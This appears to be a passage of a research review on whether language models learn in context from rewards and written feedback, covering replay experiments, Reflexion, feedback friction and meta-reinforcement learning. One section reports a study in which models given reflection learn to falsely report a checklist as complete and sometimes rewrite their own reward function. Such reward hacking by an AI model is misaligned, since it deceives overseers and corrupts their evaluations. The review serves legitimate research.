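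A second experiment used a fixed record of attempts, so that differences between the conditions could not build up over time. The prompts contained the same five attempts and differed only in the reward text. Six models tried 30 tasks from each coding benchmark, giving 360 model-task pairs. In 213 pairs, true rewards brought no improvement over independent attempts. In another 133, the model improved, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well as true ones. Only 14 pairs, or 3.9%, improved most with true rewards.

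The figure of 14 is too low to measure the reward's effect. If the three kinds of reward were equally good and never tied, true rewards should have done best by chance in about a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or 49. Ties must therefore have been common, unless true rewards did harm. The researchers counted a tie as improvement that does not depend on reward. If a model passes every test under all three conditions, the result counts as a tie, even though true rewards could not have done better than the others.

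The comparisons are also noisy. Each condition's score for a task is an average over 15 programs, and for a task that the model solves half the time, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. Noise could easily make a small real advantage look like a disadvantage. The similar average curves are better evidence of a weak reward effect than these counts.

### Which attempts the model repeats

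Kwon and colleagues also measured the policy itself. They put ten programs for one task into the prompt of Qwen-3.5-9B and followed the one with the lowest reward and the one with the highest. For each, they computed

Δ = log π(program | task, all ten) − log π(program | task, the other nine)

as an average per token. This is the gain in probability that a program gets from being in the prompt. They also let the model write new programs and counted how often it reproduced an old one, ignoring differences in layout.

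Without any rewards, Δ was 0.416 for the worst program and 0.162 for the best. A Δ of 0.416 means that each token became about 1.5 times as likely on average. The share of outputs that matched any of the ten programs rose from 16.3%, when the model saw only the task, to 34.3%. Showing the model a failed attempt therefore made it more likely to repeat it. The worst program may have gained more because it was less likely to begin with.

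True rewards changed Δ in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, to 0.360 for the worst program and 0.173 for the best. Flipping that program's reward changed Δ to 0.474 for the worst and 0.145 for the best. The largest difference from the version without rewards was 0.058, or 14% of the exposure effect of 0.416, and the researchers conclude that reward has a small effect compared with exposure. But the difference between true and flipped rewards is 0.114 for the worst program, or 27% of the exposure effect.

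The table shows how often the model reproduced each program.

| Prompt | Worst program | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten programs, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten programs, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Same, this program's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Same, all rewards set to 0 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| True rewards, this program first | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| True rewards, this program last | 3.2% | 13.2% |
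| True rewards, model writes a short thought first | 1.3% | 5.7% |

For the best program, exposure added 0.7 percentage points and the true reward added another 1.2, so the reward had the larger effect. The true rewards also led the model to repeat the best program more often than the worst, the reverse of what it did without rewards. The percentages are small and have no error bars, and some differ in the paper's appendix, which gives 2.4% instead of 1.6% for the best program with a flipped reward. But the direction is the same in both versions.

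Low rewards did little to stop the model from repeating failed programs. Even when the prompt showed the worst program with its true low reward, the model produced that program more than three times as often as when it had not seen it. When the model was instructed to try a meaningfully different direction, the share of repeated programs stayed at about 30%. A policy-gradient update, by contrast, makes a failed program less likely by construction.

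Moving the best program to the end of the prompt raised its rate from 3.0% to 13.2%, far more than any change of reward did. Adding five extra copies of the program raised the rate to 22.8%. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of the record matters more than its scores. However, the worst program gained almost nothing from the last position or from extra copies. If position had the same effect regardless of reward, both programs should have benefited. The last position may make the model give more weight to an attempt's reward, or the model may identify good code without the reward when the code is near the end of the prompt. Putting the best program last with a flipped reward would separate the two explanations, but Kwon and colleagues did not report that test.

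Copying failures does more harm when an agent stores its own work for later. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, ran three agents that searched their past work for similar tasks and used the results as examples. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records. It was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed set of 100 stored examples and 13.0% when it stored everything it did. When it stored only answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose to 38.9%, with less than half as many records as when it stored everything. On a network-security task, the same choice made much less difference (60.0% against 63.3%). As with Monea and colleagues, the benefit came from using the reward to filter examples before the model saw them.

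### What the model takes from an attempt

If the reward contributes little, the attempts themselves must account for most of the improvement. Kwon and colleagues damaged the attempts to see which properties mattered. For MBPP+, they mixed the lines of different programs, changed their order, or inserted a random token that made the code invalid. The average reward stayed between 0.24 and 0.25, the same as with intact programs. It fell to 0.12 when they used programs for a different task, and to 0.10 when they used random code tokens.

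They interpret this as reliance on surface form over meaning, but the damaged programs still contained a good deal of meaning. In one example, the mixed program for the Bell number sequence could not run because it used a variable before defining it, but it contained the correct starting value and the rule for computing each entry from earlier ones. A programmer could repair it, and a model that copies useful fragments would lose little. The experiment shows that an attempt can be useful even if it does not work as a whole.

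The ScienceWorld version is harder to interpret. Average returns were −42 with real episodes and −39 with shuffled ones, on a scale where catastrophic mistakes lose 100 points. Episodes from a different task gave −43, practically the same as real ones. No run had an empty record for comparison, so shuffling may have done no harm because the real episodes had not helped much. Episodes from ordinary independent sampling gave −32, somewhat better than the record of a full in-context learning run, so ten rounds of supposed learning had not produced better examples.

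### The same dispute about labels

Kwon and colleagues compare their results to an older finding about ordinary in-context learning, in which the prompt contains inputs with correct answers. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct answers with random ones in tasks such as judging sentiment. Across 12 combinations of model and prompting method, this lowered performance by at most about 5 percentage points. Replacing the input texts with unrelated ones lowered it by 3 to 16 points for most models, and replacing the proper labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to generate the label. The examples mainly helped the models recognize a task they already knew by showing the kind of text and the kind of answer involved, which does not require correct labels.

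Later work limited this conclusion. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels consistently, so that every positive review in the prompt was labeled "negative". Small models largely ignored the change. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% against the true labels, so it usually followed the flipped ones. Flipped labels follow a clear rule, which random labels lack, and only the larger models picked it up. Instruction tuning weakened the effect. Among Google's PaLM models, the lowest accuracy was 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never scored below random guessing.

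Labels also affect small models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 79.3% over eight tasks when given eight correctly labeled examples, and 52.8% when the labels were flipped. On sentiment tasks, about half of its answers followed the flipped labels, so the examples disrupted its answers without teaching it the reversed rule. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models can learn new tasks from labels but cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining. It also found that labels closer to the question have more influence, which resembles the effect of position on replay.

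Rewards are only partly comparable to labels, because a label gives the model the answer, while a reward of 0.4 indicates only that an answer was poor, and the model still has to find a better one. A reward works like a label when the attempt was completely right, so keeping only successful attempts turns learning from reward into ordinary in-context learning. The evidence that large models follow labels therefore makes it plausible, but does not show, that they would use rewards better than Qwen-3.5-9B does.

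### Whether the results conflict

Most of the results are compatible, and the disagreement is largely about what counts as reinforcement learning. *Reward Is Enough* requires only that scores rise as the record grows and fall when the reward is removed. Kwon and colleagues require the reward to control which attempts the model repeats. Both found that the model responds to the reward, and the replay data even show that it responds in the right direction.

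The results come closest to conflicting on ScienceWorld, where removing the reward information hurt GPT-4.1 mini in *Reward Is Enough*, but random or missing rewards made no clear difference to the two models Kwon and colleagues tested, which have 8 and 9 billion parameters. The experiments differ in more than the model. *Reward Is Enough* put the reward directly after the action that earned it, so the prompt showed that focusing on the water earned 66 points. Kwon and colleagues gave only the total for each episode, so the model had to infer which of many actions earned it. Their models also scored far lower, and when most recorded attempts are failures, the rewards do little to distinguish one attempt from another.

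The form of the feedback also matters. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the ScienceWorld numbers with words from "failure" to "success", flipping the words did hurt performance. The short written thought had a similar effect, raising the best program's replay rate to more than four times the worst one's. So part of the weakness seems to come from using a bare number without reasoning, although the GPT-5 models in the fixed-record experiment did reason and their performance still depended on reward in few tasks.

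Limiting the prompt to ten earlier attempts probably reduced the effect too. By the fiftieth coding attempt, each of the 49 earlier programs had only about a 20% chance of appearing in the prompt, so if just one had passed all the tests, it was usually missing. Filling the prompt with the highest-scoring programs worked better than filling it with the lowest-scoring ones, though its advantage over choosing at random was within the variation between runs.

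Model size cannot be the whole explanation, because Monea and colleagues found that true feedback had a clear effect on a model with 8 billion parameters. The benefit may depend more on how much the reward adds to what the model can already see. A model can often tell whether a program is any good by reading it, so a score adds little. But it cannot tell which arbitrary code stands for a lost bank card, or how closely its invented abstract matches one it has never read, and rewards helped most in tasks of this kind. No experiment has directly varied how much information the reward adds, and this would not explain why the model still tends to imitate attempts labelled as failures.

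Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters or models trained specifically to use rewards across episodes, so their conclusion does not extend to either. One experiment could settle much of the rest by testing a strong model in ScienceWorld, with a reward after each action, and comparing prompts that differ only in whether those rewards are true, flipped or missing. It should measure the average score of each new attempt, not the best score so far. If flipped rewards still made no difference, the reward would be unnecessary even where the model can see exactly which action earned it.

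## Feedback given in words, and why models fail to use all of it

A score of 0.7 on the date function shows that three of the ten tests failed. The score has only eleven possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits of information, and it doesn't identify the faulty line of code. That may be one reason bare scores had so little effect in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. A sentence of feedback can identify the faulty line and explain the error.

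### Reflexion and what a reflection adds

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely copied loop for learning from written feedback. A model attempts a task, and an evaluator (a set of tests, a simple rule or another model) decides whether the attempt succeeded. If it failed, a model reads the trajectory and the result and writes a reflection, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The loop usually keeps only the last one to three reflections.

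Suppose the test log for the second date program shows that "03/04/2025" became "2025-03-04", where the test expected "2025-04-03". A useful reflection would be: "All three failures are dates with slashes. I took the first number as the month, but the tests put the day first. Read the day first in these dates and leave the other formats alone." The score contains only the number of failures. The reflection adds what they have in common, the cause, the change to make and the code to keep.

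The model could have worked all of this out from the log while writing its third program, so the reflection adds no new information. It has the model diagnose the failure as a separate step and leaves the conclusion in the prompt as an instruction. A comment from someone who knows the company's private date format, however, can supply a rule that the model had no way to infer.

With this loop, GPT-4 went from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. On questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, a prompt with a reflection scored 8 points higher than one with only the last trajectory. Shinn and colleagues also ran the loop with parts removed on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, using tests that GPT-4 had written.

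| What GPT-4 had | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Neither tests nor reflections | 60% |
| Tests only | 60% |
| Reflections only | 52% |
| Tests and reflections | 68% |

Reflections without tests made results worse because the model could not tell when a program was already correct and kept editing it. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Tests alone probably help more than the zero gain here suggests, since *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark in several programming languages, reports an average gain of about 5 points from showing models the feedback on their failed code.

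The loop also depends on the evaluator. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. About 16% of the programs that passed GPT-4's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The loop accepted these programs because it stops as soon as the tests pass. A weaker model, StarChat-beta, gained nothing from reflecting. In WebShop, a simulated online store, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not helpful.

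### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

A model that reflects on its own work has to both find the error and fix it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated these tasks by having another model find the error. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, a full solution where one existed, and all earlier attempts, and wrote feedback on the mistake. A filter removed the correct answer from the feedback. The solver then tried again with the whole history in its prompt, for up to ten rounds. Once a problem was solved, it stayed counted as solved, so accuracy could not fall from one round to the next.

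The five solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included competition mathematics (AIME), trivia, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and long multiplication. Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below the estimated ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gap there is roughly five to seven problems.

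Detailed feedback still helped a great deal. With it, Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, nearly 27 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues call the gap that remained after this gain "feedback friction".

The ceiling is the accuracy an ideal solver would reach by using all the feedback. The estimate depends on how the unsolved problems are classified. OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the problems that the two Claude versions left unsolved by cause, and attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to the solver's failure to incorporate good feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time.

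But that label also covers a solver that tries to follow the feedback and can't. In base-16 multiplication, the feedback included the partial products and left out only the final summation, yet no model got above 20%. A model that adds badly in base 16 would fail in the same way as one that ignored the feedback. Trivia has a similar problem, since a hint that doesn't name the answer helps little if the model never learned the fact.

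Multiple-choice questions give cleaner evidence. On a question with four options, a solver that crosses off each rejected answer must be right by its fourth attempt, even if it ignores the explanations. With ten options, as on MMLU Pro, it needs at most ten attempts, and the experiment allowed eleven. So unless it gave answers in the wrong format, a model that never solved a question must have repeated an option already rejected. Jiang and colleagues observed that models often stayed with one or two options throughout.

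They tried to break the habit by raising the sampling temperature in each round, which made the answers more varied but barely more accurate. Drawing 25 answers at a time and discarding any that had already failed worked better, but accuracy still did not reach the ceiling.

### Why the solvers kept their answers

Jiang and colleagues found that friction was not consistently linked to how well known a question's subject was or to how many reasoning steps the question needed. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so a fixed set of bad questions does not explain the result.

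The model's confidence was the best predictor of whether feedback would correct an error. The researchers measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to the same prompt, grouping them by final answer and computing the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Entropy is 0 if all 50 answers agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. Feedback corrected almost none of the initial errors when entropy was near zero, but 40% to 80% of them when it was higher.

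This explanation is weaker than it looks, because the 50 samples were drawn with the feedback already in the prompt. If the model gives the same wrong answer all 50 times, the correction has failed, and the low entropy is another measure of that failure. The average token probability of the solver's first answer, which doesn't depend on feedback, predicted the gains poorly.

Some of the resistance might be reasonable. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, and a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers but also to 20% of correct ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is wrong is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, so the model should keep its answer. In the experiment, every objection was justified because feedback came only after a wrong answer, but the standard prompt did not tell the solver this.

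### Newer models differ widely in how they use feedback

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on seven benchmark variants. It compared a model's chance of solving a task in K independent attempts with its chance in K attempts with feedback after each failure. On a domain-reasoning benchmark, five independent attempts solved at most about 14% of tasks, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 reached 50% with feedback.

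Feedback reduced the differences between models on some benchmarks and increased them on others. On complex instruction following, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 33 points with independent attempts to 7 with feedback. On HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval, it grew from 11 points to 52. So a model's success with independent attempts does not reliably predict how well it revises. The coding feedback gave details of the failed tests, which can include the expected outputs, so a model could in principle pass by fitting its program to those cases.

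Better feedback can reduce friction. Yen and colleagues cite RefineBench, a benchmark on which targeted feedback brought leading models close to the maximum score. In their own tests, models tended to fix far more of the requirements they had failed when the critiques were written with access to the grading criteria.

Smaller models gain more from feedback than larger ones but still fix fewer issues. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model asked to improve flawed responses from naturalistic data fixed 70% of the issues without feedback and 89% with it. A small model went from 26% to 53%, which is still below the large model's rate without feedback.

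### Four ways a correction can fail

If a colleague comments on the second date program and the next one still fails, the fix depends on what went wrong between the comment and the new program.

*The comment is wrong.* The colleague might blame the separators when the mistake is in the order of day and month. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answers when it gave feedback to Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, yet faulty feedback still accounted for about 30% of the problems that Claude never solved on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA. On one insurance-law question, the feedback led the solver away from the correct legal theory. *Critique-RL* (2025) cites evidence that even the strongest models have great difficulty giving good feedback without an outside check.

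The paper's example of a stubborn solver may belong here too. Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops in the twentieth century. This didn't match the answer key, and after feedback to look for the "initial crop", the model answered wheat again. Wheat is a defensible answer, since Norman Borlaug's improved wheat in Mexico came before high-yielding rice in Asia.

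*The model misreads a correct comment.* It might swap the day and month in every format, including those that already worked. Yen and colleagues found a related problem, in which revisions addressed all the feedback but broke requirements that the previous version had met. There is little direct evidence on misreading. Solvers in *Feedback Friction* reported understanding the feedback more than 95% of the time, but a model trained to be agreeable would probably report this whether or not it did. The error labels do not distinguish misreading feedback from ignoring it.

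*The model goes back to its first answer.* It might acknowledge the comment and then write the month first again. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this tendency in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The probability of choosing the faulty call from four possible tool calls rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the prompt recorded the call and its error message.

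Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not say whether the call had worked. From this comparison, Gumaan attributed 83% of the effect to the text of the call, regardless of what followed it. In program repair, error messages pushed the models away from the failed code, but copying pushed them towards it more strongly. Kwon and colleagues found the same tendency in a larger model.

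Telling the models not to repeat the call did not help. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failure and starting again led to the most repetition, because a model that always picks its most likely output will give the same answer to the same prompt. These figures probably overstate the problem for leading agents. The copying effect shrank in larger models, and Gumaan created the faulty calls by altering correct ones, so the models had not produced the errors themselves.

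*The fix does not carry over to related tasks.* The third date program passes, but a week later the agent writes a spreadsheet importer for the same company and again reads dates with the month first. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes testing for this with questions related to the corrected one, which a system that has only memorised the correction will answer badly.

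Many reflections are too specific to help in other situations. In one *Reflexion* transcript from a simulated household, the agent noted that it should go to desk 1 to find the lamp, which is useful only in that room. In *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe reflections as often fragmented and context-dependent. They add that even a corrected trajectory can mislead an agent when the situation changes slightly.

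More general lessons do better. In *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) gave an agent material from similar past tasks. Lessons the model had written from its own attempts worked better than raw trajectories on WebShop, a simulated store, and on software repairs, but raw solutions were slightly better in mathematics. The comparison favours the lessons somewhat, because the model wrote each one from several attempts and their rewards, while the raw version contained a single successful attempt. Still, the lessons improved results on WebShop, where *Reflexion* had failed.

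### Training models on written feedback

Training can make a model better at revising its answers, or improve its first attempt so that it needs less feedback. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) aims mainly at revision. It trains a model on whole dialogues between a student that makes mistakes and a teacher that has extra information about the problem. The model also learns to predict the teacher's comments without seeing that information, so it has to work out what is wrong from the student's error. The trained models changed their answers more readily, while untrained ones tended to repeat them. The improvement extended to poker and Wordle, which were unrelated to the training tasks.

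*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning over an attempt, a comment and a revision improved the revision but hardly changed the first attempt. The model had learned to use comments, which it doesn't have on a first attempt. Two methods that turn the feedback into a training signal for the first attempt did better than standard GRPO.

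In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an expert model reviews a student model's trajectories, corrects each wrong action and explains the mistake. The student then trains on both the corrections and the explanations. Across four student models on customer service and online shopping tasks, this improved performance by 8% on average over training on corrected actions alone. So training can store part of the benefit of written feedback in a model's weights, where it remains when the feedback is no longer in the prompt.

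Greater receptiveness also has a drawback. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong. An agent that gave up its answer at every objection would have solved more problems in *Feedback Friction*, where the objections were always justified, but it would do worse with a careless reviewer. *Critique-RL* therefore trains the critic, rewarding it both for telling right answers from wrong ones and for giving useful advice.

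### When the reward is for the wrong thing

All of this assumes that a higher score means better work. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, studied tasks where it didn't. In one, the model had to check whether someone had completed every item on a list. Some items were unfinished, but the model earned the reward only if it falsely reported that everything was done. After each honest attempt, the researchers showed the model its low reward, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and had it try again.

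GPT-4o mini never found the dishonest solution in 10,000 separate attempts, but with reflection it found it in 2% of runs. The success rates of the three other models, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, rose from just above 0% to as much as 97%, and more capable models tended to find the solution more often and in fewer rounds. Having more tries does not explain the increase, because GPT-4o found the solution in 0.2% of separate attempts, and at that rate ten independent tries would succeed in only about 2% of runs.

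The setup made this outcome unusually likely, since no honest answer could earn the reward and a run ended only when the model cheated or ran out of attempts. In ordinary work an honest solution usually exists, and the experiment does not show whether a model would find it before finding a way to cheat. Reflection alone never led a model to tamper with the code that calculated its reward, which was the most serious form of cheating tested. All four models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for later ones.

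This result is compatible with the finding that models hardly respond to bare scores, because the models in this experiment were also asked to explain the low score and plan a better attempt. Once a model has written down a theory of what the evaluator rewards, it can follow that theory in its next attempt as it would any instruction. Kwon and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect when a short written thought made their model favour its best program more strongly.

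The model could also learn from the low score that its accurate report counted as a failure, which it could not have learned from the report itself. McKee-Reid and colleagues did not test reflection with false or missing rewards, so the request to do better may have mattered more than the score.

Reflections at least leave the plan in readable text, and Shinn and colleagues suggested monitoring them for bad intentions. In one transcript published by McKee-Reid and colleagues, the plan to deceive appears in the reflection before the model acts on it. McKee-Reid and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on successful attempts from runs with reflection. In two of three training runs, the resulting model occasionally rewrote its own reward function on a first attempt, when there was no earlier reflection to inspect, although in one published case the plan still appeared in its private reasoning.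 Fine-tuning on successes found without reflection never produced this behaviour, but the experiment was small, and two of the three comparison runs stopped early because they had too few successful examples.

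## What a network must be trained on before it can learn across episodes

Developers trained most of the language models discussed so far to predict text and follow instructions, not to get better from one attempt to the next. That may be one reason these models repeat failed programs and make little use of a score alone. Some other networks learn from reward while their weights stay fixed, because researchers trained them on tasks that required it.

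### Slow weights and fast activations

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) introduced the modern form of this training in November 2016. Both use a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward. At each step the network receives the latest observation, its own last action and the reward for that action. The researchers draw a task at random and keep the hidden state while the network works on it for some time, then clear the state and draw another task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward per task.

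This is meta-reinforcement learning. The weights change slowly, over thousands of tasks, while the hidden state changes at every step. After training, the researchers freeze the weights, so anything the network learns about a new task must be stored in its hidden state. Training counts the reward over the whole series of episodes, so early exploration can be worthwhile if it leads to more reward later. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody has to program the balance between exploring and using what the network has already learned.

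In one test by Wang and colleagues, the agent had five pulls on a slot machine with eleven arms. One arm paid 5 and nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount identified the arm that paid 5. On the first pull, the informative arm earns 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the other ten. But over five pulls, an agent that starts with the informative arm and then pulls the arm it identifies earns about 20.6 on average, while one that tries the other arms in turn until it finds the good one earns 11. The trained network started with the informative arm.

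On simpler machines with two arms, the frozen network lost less over 100 pulls than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard hand-designed methods, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. When the researchers removed the reward from its input, the network performed at chance. Kwon and colleagues saw no clear drop of this kind in language models, but the quality of an arm, unlike that of a program, can be judged only from its rewards.

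The learned procedure fits the tasks the network practised on. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on machines where one arm's chance of paying was always one minus the other's, and other networks on machines with independent arms. Each group did better than the other on the type of machine it had trained on.

The number of episodes in training also matters. Duan and colleagues trained an agent to find a target in small mazes, with two episodes per maze. Its successful paths averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. When it continued past two episodes, the average rose to 43 in the third and 44 in the fifth. The agent had little left to learn about a maze after finding the target, but it did not even maintain its second-episode performance. Training had never rewarded it for a third episode.

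Training can also fail to find the best procedure a network could carry out. On bandit problems with 50 arms and 500 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network earned 439 on average, compared with 464 for the Gittins index and 250 for random choice. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate recorded Gittins play, it matched the Gittins index. So the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning that set the weights, not from the network's capacity.

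According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), this kind of training in theory approximates the best possible policy for the tasks it draws from, if the network is expressive enough and the optimiser finds the global optimum. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) proposed that the hidden state acts as a belief about which task the agent is facing, and several small experiments supported this idea. On this view, the network learns a new task by identifying which member of a familiar family of tasks it is.

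### Imitating the history of a learner

Meta-reinforcement learning requires the network to act in live tasks throughout training. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a network on recordings instead. They ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saved every observation, action and reward, from the early, poor episodes to the later, better ones. They then cut these learning histories into stretches that could span several episodes, and trained a transformer to predict each action from what preceded it. The loss was −Σ log p(action | history, current observation), the same kind of loss that developers use to train models on text.

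Finally, they froze the transformer's weights and gave it a new task and an empty context. The context filled with the transformer's own observations, actions and rewards, and the oldest ones dropped out when it was full.

Imitation can lead to improvement here because the recorded agents were improving. At any point in a history, the agent plays a little better than it did a few episodes earlier, so the transformer has to predict a slightly better player's next action from those earlier episodes. When the context holds the transformer's own episodes, it still predicts what a slightly better player would do, and so it plays better than it did in those episodes.

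The simplest test environment was Dark Room, a grid of 9 by 9 squares with an invisible goal. The agent observed only its coordinates, had 20 steps per episode and earned a reward of 1 when it reached the goal. The goal stayed in place from one episode to the next. A harder version had 17 by 17 squares and a single reward per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which makes 6,561 (81²) possible tasks. In Watermaze, a three-dimensional environment, it had to find a hidden platform from images alone.

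The frozen transformer improved over episodes in all of these. It matched RL² in the grid environments and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. It also needed less experience on a new task than the algorithm that produced the recordings, though that algorithm's final performance was slightly better.

Part of this speed comes from how the researchers recorded the histories. In the grid environments, the original algorithm pooled the experience of 100 agents running in parallel, but each saved history came from only one of them. That agent seemed to improve quickly because it was also learning from the other 99. In another run, the researchers used a single agent and kept only every tenth episode, so the transformer trained on a sped-up history and learned to improve faster than that agent had.

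Laskin and colleagues trained the same transformer, with the same long context, on recordings of agents that had already mastered their tasks. In Dark Room and Watermaze, its performance stayed flat or got worse over episodes. An expert walks straight to the goal, so the recordings contained no examples of what to do when the goal is unknown. In Key-to-Door, the transformer improved slightly because the agent started each episode at a random position, which was sometimes near the key.

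The transformer also needed a long enough context and enough training tasks. In Dark Room, it learned a near-optimal procedure only once its context covered two to four episodes. In Key-to-Door, transformers trained on 18 tasks or fewer did not improve on new tasks, those trained on 37 to 151 improved somewhat, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

### Whether the agent only goes back to the last reward

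After the paper appeared, AI safety researchers debated whether it showed a network learning a reinforcement learning algorithm. The main objection is that the tasks were almost identical. The 81 tasks in Dark Room differ only in where the goal is. An agent can do well by returning to the place where an earlier episode in its context ended in a reward, and wandering if there is no such episode. This rule involves no planning, value estimates or gradual policy improvement, and it would be useless for a task that did not consist of returning to a fixed place.

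The failure of expert training fits this explanation too. Every expert recording was a success, so training didn't teach the transformer to change its behavior after a failure. It could pick a position that had held the goal in some training task and keep walking there even when it received no reward.

The objection also applies to the length of the experiments. Laskin and colleagues tested the grid agents for 1,000 episodes, but the context held only the last few, so by the end the agent was working from a handful of good episodes. In a large environment with random events, a few episodes would not be enough to estimate what each action leads to.

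One reply is that the best possible strategy in Dark Room is to search until you find the goal and then return to it. A perfect general learner would do the same, so the experiment cannot distinguish such a learner from an agent that follows this one simple rule. This defends the transformer, but it also means the result is no evidence of generality.

The paper's bandit experiment is better evidence against this objection. In a ten-armed bandit, the odd-numbered arms usually had the rewards during training, and the even-numbered arms usually had them during testing. The transformer did almost as well as UCB, the algorithm it had imitated, while RL² and the expert-trained version did not adapt to the change. The transformer had therefore learned more than which arms usually had the rewards. But it was still tested on a ten-armed bandit, and a rule such as "prefer the arms that have given rewards"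 works equally well for odd and even numbers. None of the experiments trained an agent on one kind of task and tested it on a different kind.

### Tests on more varied tasks

Later work tried more varied tasks, with mixed results. For *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) spent 50,000 GPU hours recording the learning histories of agents on 28,876 tasks in a grid world. The tasks differ in their rules as well as their goals. For example, a rule may replace two adjacent objects with a third. A task can have up to nine such rules, which the agent has to discover. Algorithm Distillation and a related method both struggled with new tasks of this kind. An agent can't solve these tasks just by going back to the last reward, so the result supports the objection.

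*Vintix* (2025) applied a version of Algorithm Distillation to 87 control tasks in four domains. The model corrected itself on training tasks and adapted to moderate changes in their parameters. Its successor, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), did better on new tasks but no longer imitated learning histories. It built on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which reads a shuffled sample of steps from a task and predicts what an expert would do next. The model was trained on 209 tasks, from robot hands to heating systems, and tested on 46 others. On those new tasks, it reached 102% of the expert's score in a driving domain, 100% and 92% in two control domains, and 78% in building energy management.

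This is wider generalisation than Dark Room could show, but the prompt in these runs contained expert demonstrations, so the model was learning from examples rather than from its own trial and error. The held-back tasks also came from the same ten domains as the training tasks. When the model started with an empty context on its training tasks, it improved over episodes in most domains, but in four of them it was close to the expert's level from the first episode.

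So frozen networks can learn from reward within a family of tasks, and the families have become wider. No result here shows a network that learned a procedure in one family and used it in an unrelated one. There is a separate dispute about whether a good enough imitation of a learner could keep learning indefinitely.

### Why a network would use its context at all

In the experiments above, the network has to use its context because each new task depends on hidden information that the weights can't contain. Nobody designs ordinary text this way, yet language models learn from examples in a prompt. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) investigates which properties of training data produce this ability.

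Researchers trained small transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then one more for the network to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the labels or copy one from a matching character in the sequence. The researchers tested copying with new characters given arbitrary labels, and memory with familiar characters that had no match in the sequence.

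Copying became stronger when more of the sequences were *bursty*, here meaning that the final character had already appeared three times. It also became stronger as the number of characters increased, up to 12,800, and each became rarer. Neither condition was enough alone. Giving each character several possible labels, and keeping its label consistent only within a sequence, also strengthened copying.

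Natural language has all of these properties. The name of a minor character in a novel is rare in the training data as a whole but common in that book, and in another book it refers to someone else. Memorising who the name refers to therefore helps a model much less than using the preceding pages as context.

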